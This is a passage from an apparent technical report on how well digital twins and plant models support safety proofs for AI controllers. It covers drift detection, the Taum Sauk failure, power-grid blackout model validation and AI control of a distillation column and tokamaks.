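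Scale now builds up on the jacket and slows the cooling, so the true value of the coefficient 0.9 rises by 0.001 a week. The resulting error is proportional to the temperature. At 80 degrees it grows by 0.08 a week and uses up the remaining 1.2 in week 15. But the controller normally keeps the tank at 50 degrees, where the error grows by only 0.05 a week. Even with the largest disturbance, the residual at that temperature cannot exceed 2 until week 24.

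| Week | True coefficient | Largest error at 80 degrees | Largest residual at 50 degrees | Highest temperature the tank could settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 68.0 |
| 10 | 0.910 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 75.6 |
| 15 | 0.915 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 80.0 |
| 20 | 0.920 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 85.0 |
| 24 | 0.924 | 2.72 | 2.00 | 89.5 |

For nine weeks, the proof is invalid but the alarm does not go off. The last column is calculated with the heater staying fully on and every disturbance adding 0.8 degrees, so the temperature settles at $6.8/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the true coefficient. In week 24, a tank that started at 50 degrees could pass 80 in about 19 minutes.

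The alarm is silent because the plant, at 50 degrees, still behaves as the proof assumes. The proof also covers 80 degrees, where nobody has taken a measurement. If the tank heated up, the residual would grow with the temperature, and the alarm would sound no later than the minute the tank passed 80. That might be soon enough for this tank, since a fallback controller could cut the heating and the temperature would drop at once. By then it might be too late to save a reactor that produces its own heat.

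A better test on the same readings would detect the fouling much earlier. Suppose the disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.8 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.46. By week 10 the average residual is 0.5, just over one standard deviation. A CUSUM with $\nu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 8.5$ would then typically raise an alarm within about 15 minutes, with five weeks to spare.

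Engineers can also estimate the coefficient directly. Each minute gives

$$\frac{x_{k+1} - u_k}{x_k} = a + \frac{w_k}{x_k}$$

At 50 degrees, one such estimate can be off by 0.016, or 16 weeks' worth of fouling. Averaging a day's 1,440 estimates reduces the standard error to about 0.00024, which is small enough to detect one week's fouling. The engineers can then clean the jacket before the coefficient rises to 0.915. This closes the nine-week gap, but only if the disturbances average out. If a heat source missing from the twin adds a steady 0.5 degrees a minute, the estimate will be off by 0.01, or ten weeks' worth of fouling, however long the engineers average.

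*Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (Imhogiemhe, Jus and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that identifies which parameter of a heating and flow process has changed and then estimates its new value. It did this accurately in simulation, but each test changed only one parameter, once. A parameter that rises gradually, or two that change together, would be harder to identify.

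### How recalibration can hide a fault

Many twins adjust their parameters automatically. In the heated tank, a twin that re-estimated the coefficient every week would keep predicting the temperature well. Its average residual would stay near zero, so neither the threshold nor the CUSUM would raise an alarm. In week 24 the twin would correctly estimate the coefficient at 0.924, but the safety proof would still rely on a value of at most 0.915. The problem would be detectable from the twin's parameters but not from its residuals.

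Addington (2026), in *From IT Security to Reality Risk*, proposes updating the twin in separate steps instead of letting it relearn continuously. A person would have to approve each update after checking how far the new model has moved from a fixed baseline. For the tank, the baseline would be 0.9 and the allowed change 0.015. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes a related precaution, in which an updated model runs alongside the one in use and can affect decisions only after passing validation.

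These rules work less well when the twin attributes a fault to the wrong cause. Suppose the tank's thermometer has come to read 5 degrees low. The controller keeps the reading at 50, so the tank is really at 55. A hotter tank loses more heat, so the heater has to work harder, and the twin interprets this as better cooling. In week 15, when the true coefficient is 0.915, the twin's estimate is

$$0.915 - \frac{5 \times (1 - 0.915)}{50} = 0.9065$$

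The estimate would not reach 0.915 until week 23, eight weeks too late. The twin would predict the thermometer reading very accurately throughout. A person reviewing the updates would see a plausible, slow rise in fouling and approve each one. If the jacket were not fouling at all, the mistake would be easier to spot, because the estimate would fall to 0.89, implying better cooling, which scale cannot cause. With both faults present, only an independent measurement, such as a second thermometer, would reveal the problem.

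*Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of twins for membrane plants, warns that continuous retraining can carry faulty sensor readings into the model or gradually move it outside its validated range. Some fault detectors have the same weakness. *Online Sensor Fault Detection Using Machine Learning Algorithms* describes one for a laboratory reactor that periodically retrains and sets its alarm thresholds using recent data classed as normal. This saves computing time and helps the detector keep up with harmless changes. But a slow enough fault could pass as normal in every period, and both the model and the thresholds would adapt to it.

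### Detection on data from real plants

Much of the evidence for drift detectors comes from simulated plants, because companies seldom publish records from real ones. *NoBOOM*, a collection of datasets that includes labelled records from a running process at the chemical company BASF, says that simulated data are generally not a sufficient replacement for real data.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on records from a real test loop at a sodium facility, with 143 channels of data, and from a simulated chemical plant. Blakely added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both and allowed each detector to flag 0.1 per cent of normal readings, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. For a slow sensor drift with occasional dropouts, the best classical statistical method flagged essentially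 all the affected readings in both systems. The best neural network did equally well on the simulated plant but flagged only 10 per cent of them on the real loop. For an artificial oscillation in the flow, the best classical method flagged 100 per cent of the affected readings on the simulated plant and 6 per cent on the real loop.

Some detectors missed particular faults. A detector that measured how quickly readings change could not detect a constant offset, because shifting every reading by the same amount leaves the changes as they were. It also rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a frozen sensor has no noise. When the disturbance was a replay of earlier readings, the best detectors of every type caught almost none of it in either plant.

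The good result for sensor drift warrants some caution. Blakely made the test data by adding disturbances to periods the detectors had been trained on, so the study doesn't show how they would perform months later, when the plant itself had changed. The record was also almost entirely steady running, with no start-ups or shutdowns.

For *Detectability of controlled leaks in an Andean water transmission main*, Benavides-Muñoz and Cheung (2026) created real faults by opening a valve on a working water main in Ecuador seven times, for 90 to 120 seconds each. They recorded flow and pressure every 30 seconds. They set the valve to release 3 to 5 per cent of the flow, but the upstream flow meter registered an average drop of only 0.5 per cent. None of the five detection methods located the start of the leaks more often than chance. Two versions of one method flagged six of the seven leaks in the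 pressure data, but they also raised false alarms at a rate of 560 to 960 a day.

Such short leaks gave the detectors only three or four readings. The researchers calculate that a CUSUM tuned to the observed drop and set to give one false alarm a day would need 12 to 29 minutes to detect a leak that continued. That would be fast enough for fouling, which takes weeks to matter, but might be too slow for a blocked cooling line.

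Evidence on naturally occurring faults comes from district heating, in which a central plant sends hot water to many buildings. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) used records from 93 substations, the units that transfer the heat into buildings. Its detector recognised normal behaviour with 98 per cent accuracy and found 60 per cent of the faults before the customer reported a problem, by an average of 3.9 days. This early warning is useful for maintenance, but the detector gave none for the other 40 per cent of faults.

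Detecting a fault 3.9 days before the customer reports it also doesn't show how long the fault had already existed. *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating* (2026), which draws on 807 fault reports from Aalborg, Denmark, notes that a report may come days or weeks after the fault appears, so the true starting date is unknown. A safety proof needs the delay from that date to detection, because the proof may be void for that whole period.

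Researchers who introduce the drift themselves can measure exactly how long detection takes. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) did this with a twin of a 3D-printing process. The drift began at step 200 and the detector raised an alarm at step 207. The twin then updated itself, and the detector had to learn what was normal for the updated twin. When conditions later became noisier, two versions of the method gave false alarms in 23 of 30 runs. According to the paper, it is hard to set a reliable alarm limit from the little data available just after an update, and waiting for more would delay the update.

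### The Taum Sauk reservoir

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stored energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir, then generated electricity by letting it flow back down through turbines. Operators controlled the pumps remotely. The reservoir had no spillway, so only the level sensors and the pump controls prevented it from overflowing. On 14 December 2005 it overflowed, and the dam failed. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees such dams, appointed Hendron and colleagues to find out why.

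The plant's control program contained a simple model, though not a digital twin. It calculated the water level from pressure sensors deep in the reservoir, assuming they stayed at a fixed height. The owner, AmerenUE, had installed the sensors in 2004 along with a new waterproof liner. To avoid piercing the liner, it did not anchor the sensor pipes to the concrete behind it. The flow from the pumps bent the pipes and pulled the sensors upward, where the pressure was lower, so the program calculated a level below the true one.

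Staff noticed the drift on September 27, when the display showed the water at its usual maximum but two employees who went to look found it within four inches of the top of the wall. Staff dropped one of the three sensors, which disagreed with the others by a foot, and added 0.4 feet to the average of the remaining two. This brought the reading closer to what the employees had seen but left the pipes loose. In early October staff saw that the pipes had moved, and they lowered the automatic shutdown level by two feet as a precaution.

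On 13 December the sensors read 4.2 feet lower than a pressure gauge at the power station, although the two had agreed closely in the first three months of the year. The gauge was less precise and could measure the level only while the water was still. Even so, an automatic comparison with a generous threshold of two feet would have raised an alarm the day before the failure.

At 5:15 the next morning, an operator stopped the last pump just before it would have shut down automatically. The display showed the water 3.3 feet below the lowest point of the wall, but the water was about half a foot above that point. The overflow washed away the rock behind the wall, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure* reports that more than a billion gallons ran down the mountain, knocked a house off its foundation and injured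 three children.

A separate backup system, which did not depend on the faulty pressure sensors, should have stopped the pumps when water touched two electrical probes near the top of the wall. It worked when engineers tested it in 2004, but somebody later raised the probes, and the panel could not discover when or why. Parts of the wall had also sunk by one to two feet since the 1960s, and the backup did not account for this. As a result, the upper probe was 0.7 feet above the lowest point of the wall, and water could pour over 33 of the wall's panels without reaching it. An edit to the control logic also meant that both probes had to be wet for a full minute before the pumps would stop.

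Water Power Magazine reports that the staff of Missouri's utility regulator concluded the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable and had failed to repair them. The regulator's staff called the disaster a management failure. The plant kept pumping for 11 weeks after its own staff first corrected the reading.

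## How well have models of electricity grids predicted real disturbances?

Electricity grids have the longest public record of physical systems running alongside detailed models. For decades, operators have fed sensor data into these models and used them to decide how much power the lines can safely carry. Large disturbances push a grid into conditions that nobody would create on purpose, and engineers can afterwards compare recordings of the grid's behavior with the model's predictions.

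Grid operators rely on two kinds of model. A planning model contains equations for a grid's generators, lines, controls and customers' loads, with parameters from the equipment's owners. Engineers use it to simulate hypothetical faults and use the results to set limits on power flows. Every few minutes, a state estimator calculates the voltages and flows that best fit the meter readings and switch positions, much as data reconciliation does for a chemical plant. Other programs start from that estimate and check whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line or generator. Together the two models amount to a twin, since the estimator tracks the grid's present state and the planning model predicts what would follow from it.

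A history of blackouts makes grid models look worse than they are in daily use, because it omits the problems that operators avoided after a model warned them. Blackouts are still the right cases to examine here, since a safety proof is mostly about rare and severe events.

### The western blackout of 1996

On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America split into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power, a total of 30,390 MW of load. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) checked whether the region's standard planning model could reproduce the event. They worked at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission grid.

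The disturbance began at 15:42, when a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to other lines. Five minutes later, two smaller lines failed, and 13 generators at the McNary power plant began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. The power flowing from the Northwest to California started to swing up and down roughly every four seconds. The swings grew until the lines to California disconnected, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator tripped.

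Engineers describe such swings by their damping ratio $\zeta$. Each swing differs in size from the one before by the factor

$$e^{-2\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$$

so swings die out if $\zeta$ is positive and grow if it is negative. Just before the break-up, the measured damping was −7.62 per cent, which means that each swing was about 62 per cent larger than the last.

The standard model combined data from the individual utilities. Kosterev and colleagues set its starting conditions from measurements, and it accurately represented the flows before the final failures. But it wrongly predicted that the grid would then remain stable, with swings that died away and no decline in voltage. When the McNary generators tripped, the simulated frequency dipped only 60 per cent as far as the real one. An operator who trusted this model would have seen no reason to reduce the flow to California.

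The engineers then made five changes:

1. They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current line to southern California with a detailed one that included its controls. In the real event, these controls had switched mode and made the swings worse.
2. They added automatic generation control, which had raised the output of three hydroelectric plants to make up for the lost generators and so put more load on lines already under stress. Simulations of this kind usually leave it out.
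3. They switched off the simulated speed governors on large steam turbines, because many such plants take minutes to respond to a fall in frequency. The simulated frequency then matched the recording very closely.
4. They added the controls that had limited how much reactive power the generators on the lower Columbia River supplied. Reactive power delivers no energy, but supplying it raises the local voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. At one plant, an operator had reduced it by hand.
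5. They replaced part of the customers' load with electric motors, since air conditioning and irrigation made up much of the demand that Saturday.

The revised model reproduced the growing swings well, as this comparison of their frequency and damping shows.

| Stage | Recorded | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After the hydroelectric plants raised their output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
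| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

Some of this agreement comes from tuning, because the engineers changed the loads only after finding that the other four changes still left the simulated grid with too much damping. However, the revised model also matched the average voltages, the direct-current line's change of mode and the timing of the swings in different places. Adjusting the loads alone could hardly have produced all these matches, so the engineers had probably found the real mechanism.

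Utilities adopted the changes on an interim basis, but another oscillation followed on 4 August 2000, when Alberta separated from the rest of the western grid. VanZandt's (2013) slides, *The Reasons We Need Better Models*, compare measured and simulated power at the California–Oregon border, and the simulation again failed to match what happened. It is unclear from the slides whether the simulation used the revised model, so this may have been a second failure of the old one. VanZandt, who managed a programme of high-speed sensors for the western grid, rated its transmission models as fairly good and its generator models as improving, and thought its load models needed the most work.

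### Testing one power plant at a time

After 1996, the western grid's coordinating body required owners to test their power plants and update the results every five years. Bonneville also installed sensors where plants connect to the grid. These sensors have synchronised clocks and record voltage and current many times a second. Engineers can feed the recorded voltage and frequency into a plant's model and compare its output with the plant's real output. This largely removes the rest of the grid as a source of error.

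Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues (2014) report in *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* that, in Bonneville's experience, 60 to 70 per cent of the models developed by plant owners did not accurately predict how their plants behaved in real disturbances. Common faults included poor models of turbine governors and of power system stabilisers, which damp swings. Some models also had different control settings from the actual plant.

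Repeated testing can produce a good model. For a 1,100 MW nuclear plant, engineers used four disturbances to develop a new model and ten later ones to check and recalibrate it. A good model can also expose a fault in the equipment. In 2009, Bonneville's engineers noticed that the generators at Grand Coulee Dam were not responding to an oscillation as their model predicted. They suspected that a stabiliser was not working, and the plant's operator confirmed that it wasn't.

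Improving individual plant models did not quickly fix the model of the whole grid. On 4 July 2012, Arizona lost 1,700 MW of generation, and the model of the western grid could not closely predict the grid's frequency or the extra power that flowed along a major route. It did better once engineers refitted the governor data, which had also been wrong in 1996.

### Two missing line outages in 2003

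The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The joint task force that investigated it found several causes, including overgrown trees and a failed alarm system at an Ohio utility. It also found that the regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), lacked a working state estimator for most of the afternoon.

A state estimator needs correct data on which lines are in service. Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 1,000 MW between them. If one trips, their meters read 1,000 and 0. An estimator that still counts both lines as in service calculates 500 MW on each, and no choice of voltages can make its model fit the readings.

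At about 12:15, MISO's estimator began to show a large mismatch of this sort. A line in Indiana had tripped, but the estimator didn't receive that line's status automatically. An analyst switched off the program's five-minute timer to look for the problem, corrected the line's status and obtained a good solution at about 13:00, but forgot to switch the timer back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restarted it, but by then a line in Ohio had also tripped. That line belonged to a utility outside MISO's area, so MISO's operators weren't monitoring it, and the estimator failed again. Staff found the cause after telephoning the neighbouring coordinator. The estimator was running automatically again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. Three major lines in northern Ohio had failed in the previous hour.

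The equations were adequate here, and the mismatch correctly signalled a problem. But it didn't show which line was responsible, and without a solution MISO could not check the effect of one more failure. A runtime monitor for an AI controller could leave its operators in the same position.

### Solar plants and their settings

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which electronic inverters convert to the grid's alternating current. Many wind turbines connect through similar electronics. An inverter's response depends mostly on its software, whereas a conventional generator's spinning rotor resists sudden changes in frequency regardless of software. An inverter model with the wrong settings can therefore predict the wrong response even if its equations are right.

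The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2025), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output. The cuts totalled nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. NERC names poor modelling and poor studies as contributing causes.

NERC also asked owners for the settings in their equipment. For 150 plants, it compared these settings with the model file the owner had submitted and with the shared planning model of the whole interconnected grid. The table shows how often the values matched.

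| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Field and shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Gain when the frequency is too high | 40% | 30% |
| Gain when the frequency is too low | 41% | 46% |
| Low-frequency deadband | 42% | 35% |
| High-frequency deadband | 40% | 33% |
| Low voltage that triggers ride-through mode | 38% | 27% |
| High voltage that triggers ride-through mode | 52% | 37% |

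A deadband is a range of small deviations to which the plant does not respond, and ride-through mode is meant to keep the plant connected during a disturbance. The gains determine how strongly the plant responds to frequency. With a gain of 20, a frequency 0.1 Hz above the deadband on a 60 Hz grid makes the plant cut its output by $20 \times 0.1/60$, or 3.3 per cent of its capacity. If the model uses a gain of 20 but the real gain is 10, the plant cuts its output by only half as much as the model predicts.

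The 87 per cent agreement in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a setting with only two possible values often matches by chance. If the same plants answered every question, at most 27 per cent of them can have matched the shared model on all seven settings. The percentages don't show how large the mismatches were or how many would have changed the result of a simulation. Some mismatches may be errors in the owners' reports rather than in the models, since many owners needed help from manufacturers or consultants to find their own plants' settings. Anyone building a twin would have to get the settings from the same people, so the same errors could enter the twin.

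Much of the disagreement existed before owners passed on any data. The field value for the high-frequency gain matched the owner's model file at only 40 per cent of plants, and the match was somewhat worse once the data reached the shared model.

In May 2025, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Essential Actions to Industry*, which states that planning studies had not predicted the major events and that NERC could not replicate them afterwards in its own studies. This is a worse result than for the 1996 blackout, which engineers eventually reproduced. The alert urged owners to compare their installed equipment with their models and to track software updates, which can unintentionally reset control parameters to factory defaults. Owners had to acknowledge the alert and report what they were doing, but faced no penalty for ignoring its advice.

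In February 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved five new binding standards. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) requires planners to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, both for steady flows and for local disturbances. The order also distinguishes validation against measurements from "model verification", which means reviewing documents to confirm that a model's structure and parameters represent the equipment. NERC's comparison of settings was close to verification in this sense, while the 1996 study was validation.

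The rules require owners of inverter-based plants to supply a detailed model that follows the electrical waveform within each cycle, but exempt plants that are already running when the standard takes effect if the manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Several grid operators objected that they couldn't assess their systems accurately without these models. NERC replied that owners would have to stress their equipment deliberately to build the models, which could endanger the grid, and that planners could use generic models instead. FERC agreed. Planners may therefore have to represent these plants with a model that doesn't describe any particular installation.

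Inaccurate inverter models have also misled operators while a grid was running. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes a 2023 blackout in Brazil that began when a relay problem tripped a single line. Nearby lines then tripped in a cascade, and about 30 million people lost power. The operator's models had not shown that the grid was at risk.

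### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found no single cause, but the central problem was that the voltage rose out of control.

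Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant's output fell, it absorbed less and the voltage rose. Once the voltage passed a plant's protective limit, the plant disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. Slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) list three groups of disconnections within about 20 seconds, totalling 355, 727 and 928 MW respectively. EPRI gives the plants' power factor as between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output, so these 2,010 MW of generation could have been absorbing up to about 400 megavars.

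Nobody has published a clear account of what simulations had predicted for that day. EPRI reports that the Spanish operator had used a study the day before to choose which generators should run to control the voltage, including two in the south-west. One of those two became unavailable that night, and the operator did not schedule a replacement. During the morning, control-room staff carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage. The grid that collapsed therefore probably differed from the one the operator had studied. The investigation reports EPRI reviewed did not disclose which lines and generators the operator had assumed in the study, or how the control room's simulation tools had performed.

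EPRI wrote its review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in who is blamed, and based it on reports that preceded the final one. But ENTSO-E's summary of the final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), also lists causes without comparing the day's events with a forecast. EPRI adds that control-room tools typically rerun every five or ten minutes, or when triggered. Even an accurate tool on that schedule could have missed the entire final collapse.

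After the event, the panel simulated what might have prevented it. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, whereas more inertia from spinning generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. These findings are useful for deciding what to build, but they are weaker evidence that the model was right, because the panel could not fully establish the sequence of events the model would have to match.

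WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's description of the gaps in its data. The panel couldn't determine why some generators tripped before the blackout because their owners had no fault recordings. Many events happened so close together that poorly synchronised clocks left their order uncertain. Others happened in parts of the grid that the transmission operators couldn't fully observe, and the panel had to estimate the lost power. It warned that its list of trips might be incomplete. Rooftop solar was especially hard to account for. Power Magazine reports that the net load on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop systems switched off, and the evidence for this came from two inverter manufacturers. The panel recommended that operators save a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after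 any future event.

*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the cascade on a standard 39-node test grid. This supports the panel's explanation of how one disconnection led to the next, but a simulation of a test grid can't show that a model of Spain's grid would have predicted the blackout.

Some of the errors were much simpler. ENTSO-E's slides report that many generators' protection settings differed from the applicable requirements or didn't suit the grid. Some plants disconnected at voltages below the required limit, and some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. A model that assumed compliance with the rules would have shown these plants still running. It would also have overestimated the reactive power from several large conventional generators, which provided the required amount less than 75 per cent of the time.

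The emergency plans worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. They automatically disconnected customers when the frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of power. But this collapse began with excessive voltage, and EPRI suggests that disconnecting customers may have raised the voltage further.

### Does it matter that a grid is not closed?

One could reasonably object that the failures of grid models are weak evidence about the twin of a closed facility such as a chemical reactor. A reactor has a fixed set of pipes, whereas a grid serves millions of customers who can plug in whatever they like.

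This objection is right for some of the errors. In 1996, nobody could list the air conditioners and irrigation pumps that were running. In 2025, Spain's operators couldn't see the rooftop solar systems. A clearer case came in February 2025, when distribution-connected solar inverters across Sri Lanka switched off during a fault and the whole country of 22 million people lost power. EPRI reports that the grid owner's staff went door to door collecting records from thousands of inverters to find out why. A closed facility should have little equipment that its operators can't see.

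Most of the other errors concerned equipment whose owners could have kept accurate records of it. The first four changes to the 1996 model all dealt with power plants or transmission equipment. So did Bonneville's finding about plant models, NERC's comparison of settings and the protection limits in Spain. Unpredictable customers don't explain errors such as an owner's model file containing the wrong gain for its inverter.

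A single operator would still have an advantage. FERC estimates that the United States has 1,834 registered generator owners, and a grid model depends on the data they all submit. A company that owns an entire factory could have software read every controller's settings each hour and compare them with the twin. This would catch many of the mismatches that NERC found, and a similar link would have given MISO the status of its missing lines. We can't tell from the grid record how many errors would remain. Common ownership alone doesn't prevent mismatches, because NERC found them between individual companies' equipment and their own model files.

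The 1996 study also can't fully separate the two sources of error. The simulated swings still had too much damping after the first four changes, and they matched the real ones only after the engineers also changed the loads. Correct power plant data alone would have made the model much better, but perhaps not good enough to predict the blackout.

For a safety proof, a wrong number is easier to handle than a missing mechanism. A proof can cover every inverter gain between 0 and 20, so an error within that range doesn't invalidate it. But the standard model in 1996 had no automatic generation control, and changing the gains in its existing equations could not have added it. Engineers could have covered its effects by allowing the three hydroelectric plants in the model to raise their output at any time, by any amount up to their capacity. The proof might then have required reducing the limit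 on power sent to California, and the utilities would have had to accept the reduction before they had recorded evidence that it was necessary.

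## What have AI controllers in real facilities relied on for safety?

AI systems already adjust valves in a Japanese chemical plant, magnets and heating beams in experimental fusion devices, a rod in an American research reactor, and the cooling of Google's data centres. Engineers trained most of these controllers in a simulator before connecting them to the plant. None of the developers has reported a proof that its controller is safe, so they had to protect the equipment in other ways.

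### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber from butadiene, which its Yokkaichi plant first separates from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points, using a distillation column. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level or the product's quality suffers, and heating the column with waste heat saves steam. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to balance these aims, because conventional controllers could not do it well enough.

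Yokogawa, which sells industrial control systems and sponsored that article, supplied an AI controller based on reinforcement learning. Such a program tries different actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score well. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller there so that its early mistakes would not affect the real column. They then studied its choices and trained it further if they could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy saving. For the next six months, the controller only recommended settings, which operators reviewed and entered by hand if they accepted them.

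At this stage, the real column provided evidence only about the recommendations that operators approved. Once the AI had direct control, it could carry out actions that operators would have rejected. In Yokogawa's case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

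They were free to stop the AI and return to conventional control. Fixed rules limited the AI's settings, and the plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action or stop equipment when conditions are dangerous. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said at a conference covered by Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controlled the column for 840 hours. Operators never took over, and all the product met its specification. Yokogawa (2022) announced this as the first time an AI had autonomously controlled a chemical plant for so long. That April, after a maintenance shutdown, engineers installed a version revised with data from the trial. It coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed, and it used about 40 per cent less steam than the operators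 had. Yokogawa (2023) reported that, after almost a year of testing, ENEOS would formally adopt the system. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, and according to ENEOS the model had caused no problems.

This is a long record for an AI controller but short by the standards of a safety specification. If problems occur at random and at a constant rate, four trouble-free years show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that they occur no more than about once every 16 months on average. The controller was also revised in 2022, so the 35-day trial tested a different version from the one that ran afterwards.

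Neither the case study nor the article gives a figure for how closely the simulator matched the column. ENEOS may not have needed one, because an inaccurate simulator would probably have produced a controller that wasted steam or let the level drift, and the operators had six months to notice either problem. Staff report that the AI keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and they hope to reduce this to about 2 per cent.

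They would also like to use the AI in the downstream plant that polymerises butadiene into rubber. Polymerisation gives off heat, so that plant would be more like the cooled reactor, where normal operation provides little information about a runaway.

### Plasmas in fusion devices

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold plasma, a hot and electrically charged gas, away from its walls. The plasma can escape control within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to steer it by hand. Researchers have good equations for how the magnets move the plasma, but their models of the heat and turbulence inside it are much less certain.

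In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne published the best-known test of AI control in a tokamak. They trained a neural network in a simulator, then used it to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils on the TCV tokamak 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller started each plasma and then handed control to the network. The network produced a range of plasma shapes without further training on the real device, and briefly held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

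The simulator computed the plasma's shape, position and current, but it represented much of the physics inside the plasma with a few adjustable parameters. The researchers varied these during training so the network could not depend on one exact set of values. They also penalised the network for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was poor.

The penalty works like a less strict operating envelope. It teaches the network to avoid a region but does not prevent it from going there. It also covers only the errors the researchers knew about, so the network can still exploit any others.

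Limits on a controller's output are easier to enforce. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that connects AI models to the DIII-D tokamak in the United States. The program checks incoming measurements for errors, such as a temperature that isn't above zero or a reading that is too old. If a measurement that a controller needs is faulty, the controller gives no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, the program passes on neither and informs the operators. It then limits any remaining commands to a fixed range, and lower layers of the control system apply many of the same limits again.

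The researchers report five experiments with this arrangement. In one, a network trained in a simulator set the power of the heating beams and microwaves within the fixed limits. In another, an AI model estimated the probability of a damaging instability called a tearing mode. When the estimate passed 10 per cent, a simple rule pointed one microwave source at the place where the instability would form, and at 20 per cent it added a second. People can inspect that rule even though they can't easily inspect the model that supplies the probability.

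Giving no command is a weak fallback for a plasma, because the plasma keeps changing without one. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest adding a planned shutdown sequence. A fallback in the Simplex architecture must keep the system safe, and nobody has shown that giving no command would do this for a plasma.

### A plasma that falls

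A tall, narrow plasma performs better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, the magnetic field pushes it further in the same direction. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent experiments at EXL-50U, a tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN, ended with a sudden loss of the plasma, and that vertical movement caused 77 per cent of those losses.

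One AI controller was trained in a simulator to hold the plasma at the right height. The simulator treated the plasma as a rigid body and calculated the currents in the coils and the surrounding metal, using 386 variables in one case. Every 10 milliseconds it switched to a new set of equations derived from measurements of a real experiment. This made it similar to a digital twin, but it reconstructed past experiments rather than following the current one.

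To check the simulator, the researchers ran the tokamak's conventional controller in it and compared the results with recordings of two experiments. The first attempts matched poorly. In one, the simulated plasma tended to swing widely or escape control, while the real plasma had only oscillated. The curves agreed much better after the researchers multiplied the simulated position reading by 2.6 for one experiment and 2.3 for the other, and added noise. But they had chosen each factor to fit its own experiment, so the agreement doesn't show that the simulator could have predicted either result in advance.

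The researchers next designed controllers using data from one experiment and tested them on a simulation of another. The plasma had to rise by 50 mm, stay there and return. Settling time in the table is how long the controller took to bring the error within 5 mm and keep it there for 20 milliseconds. Accumulated error gives more weight to later errors.

| Controller | Settling time | Accumulated error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage |
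|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| Calculated from a two-variable model | Never settled | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| AI | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| AI with a correction for lasting errors | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

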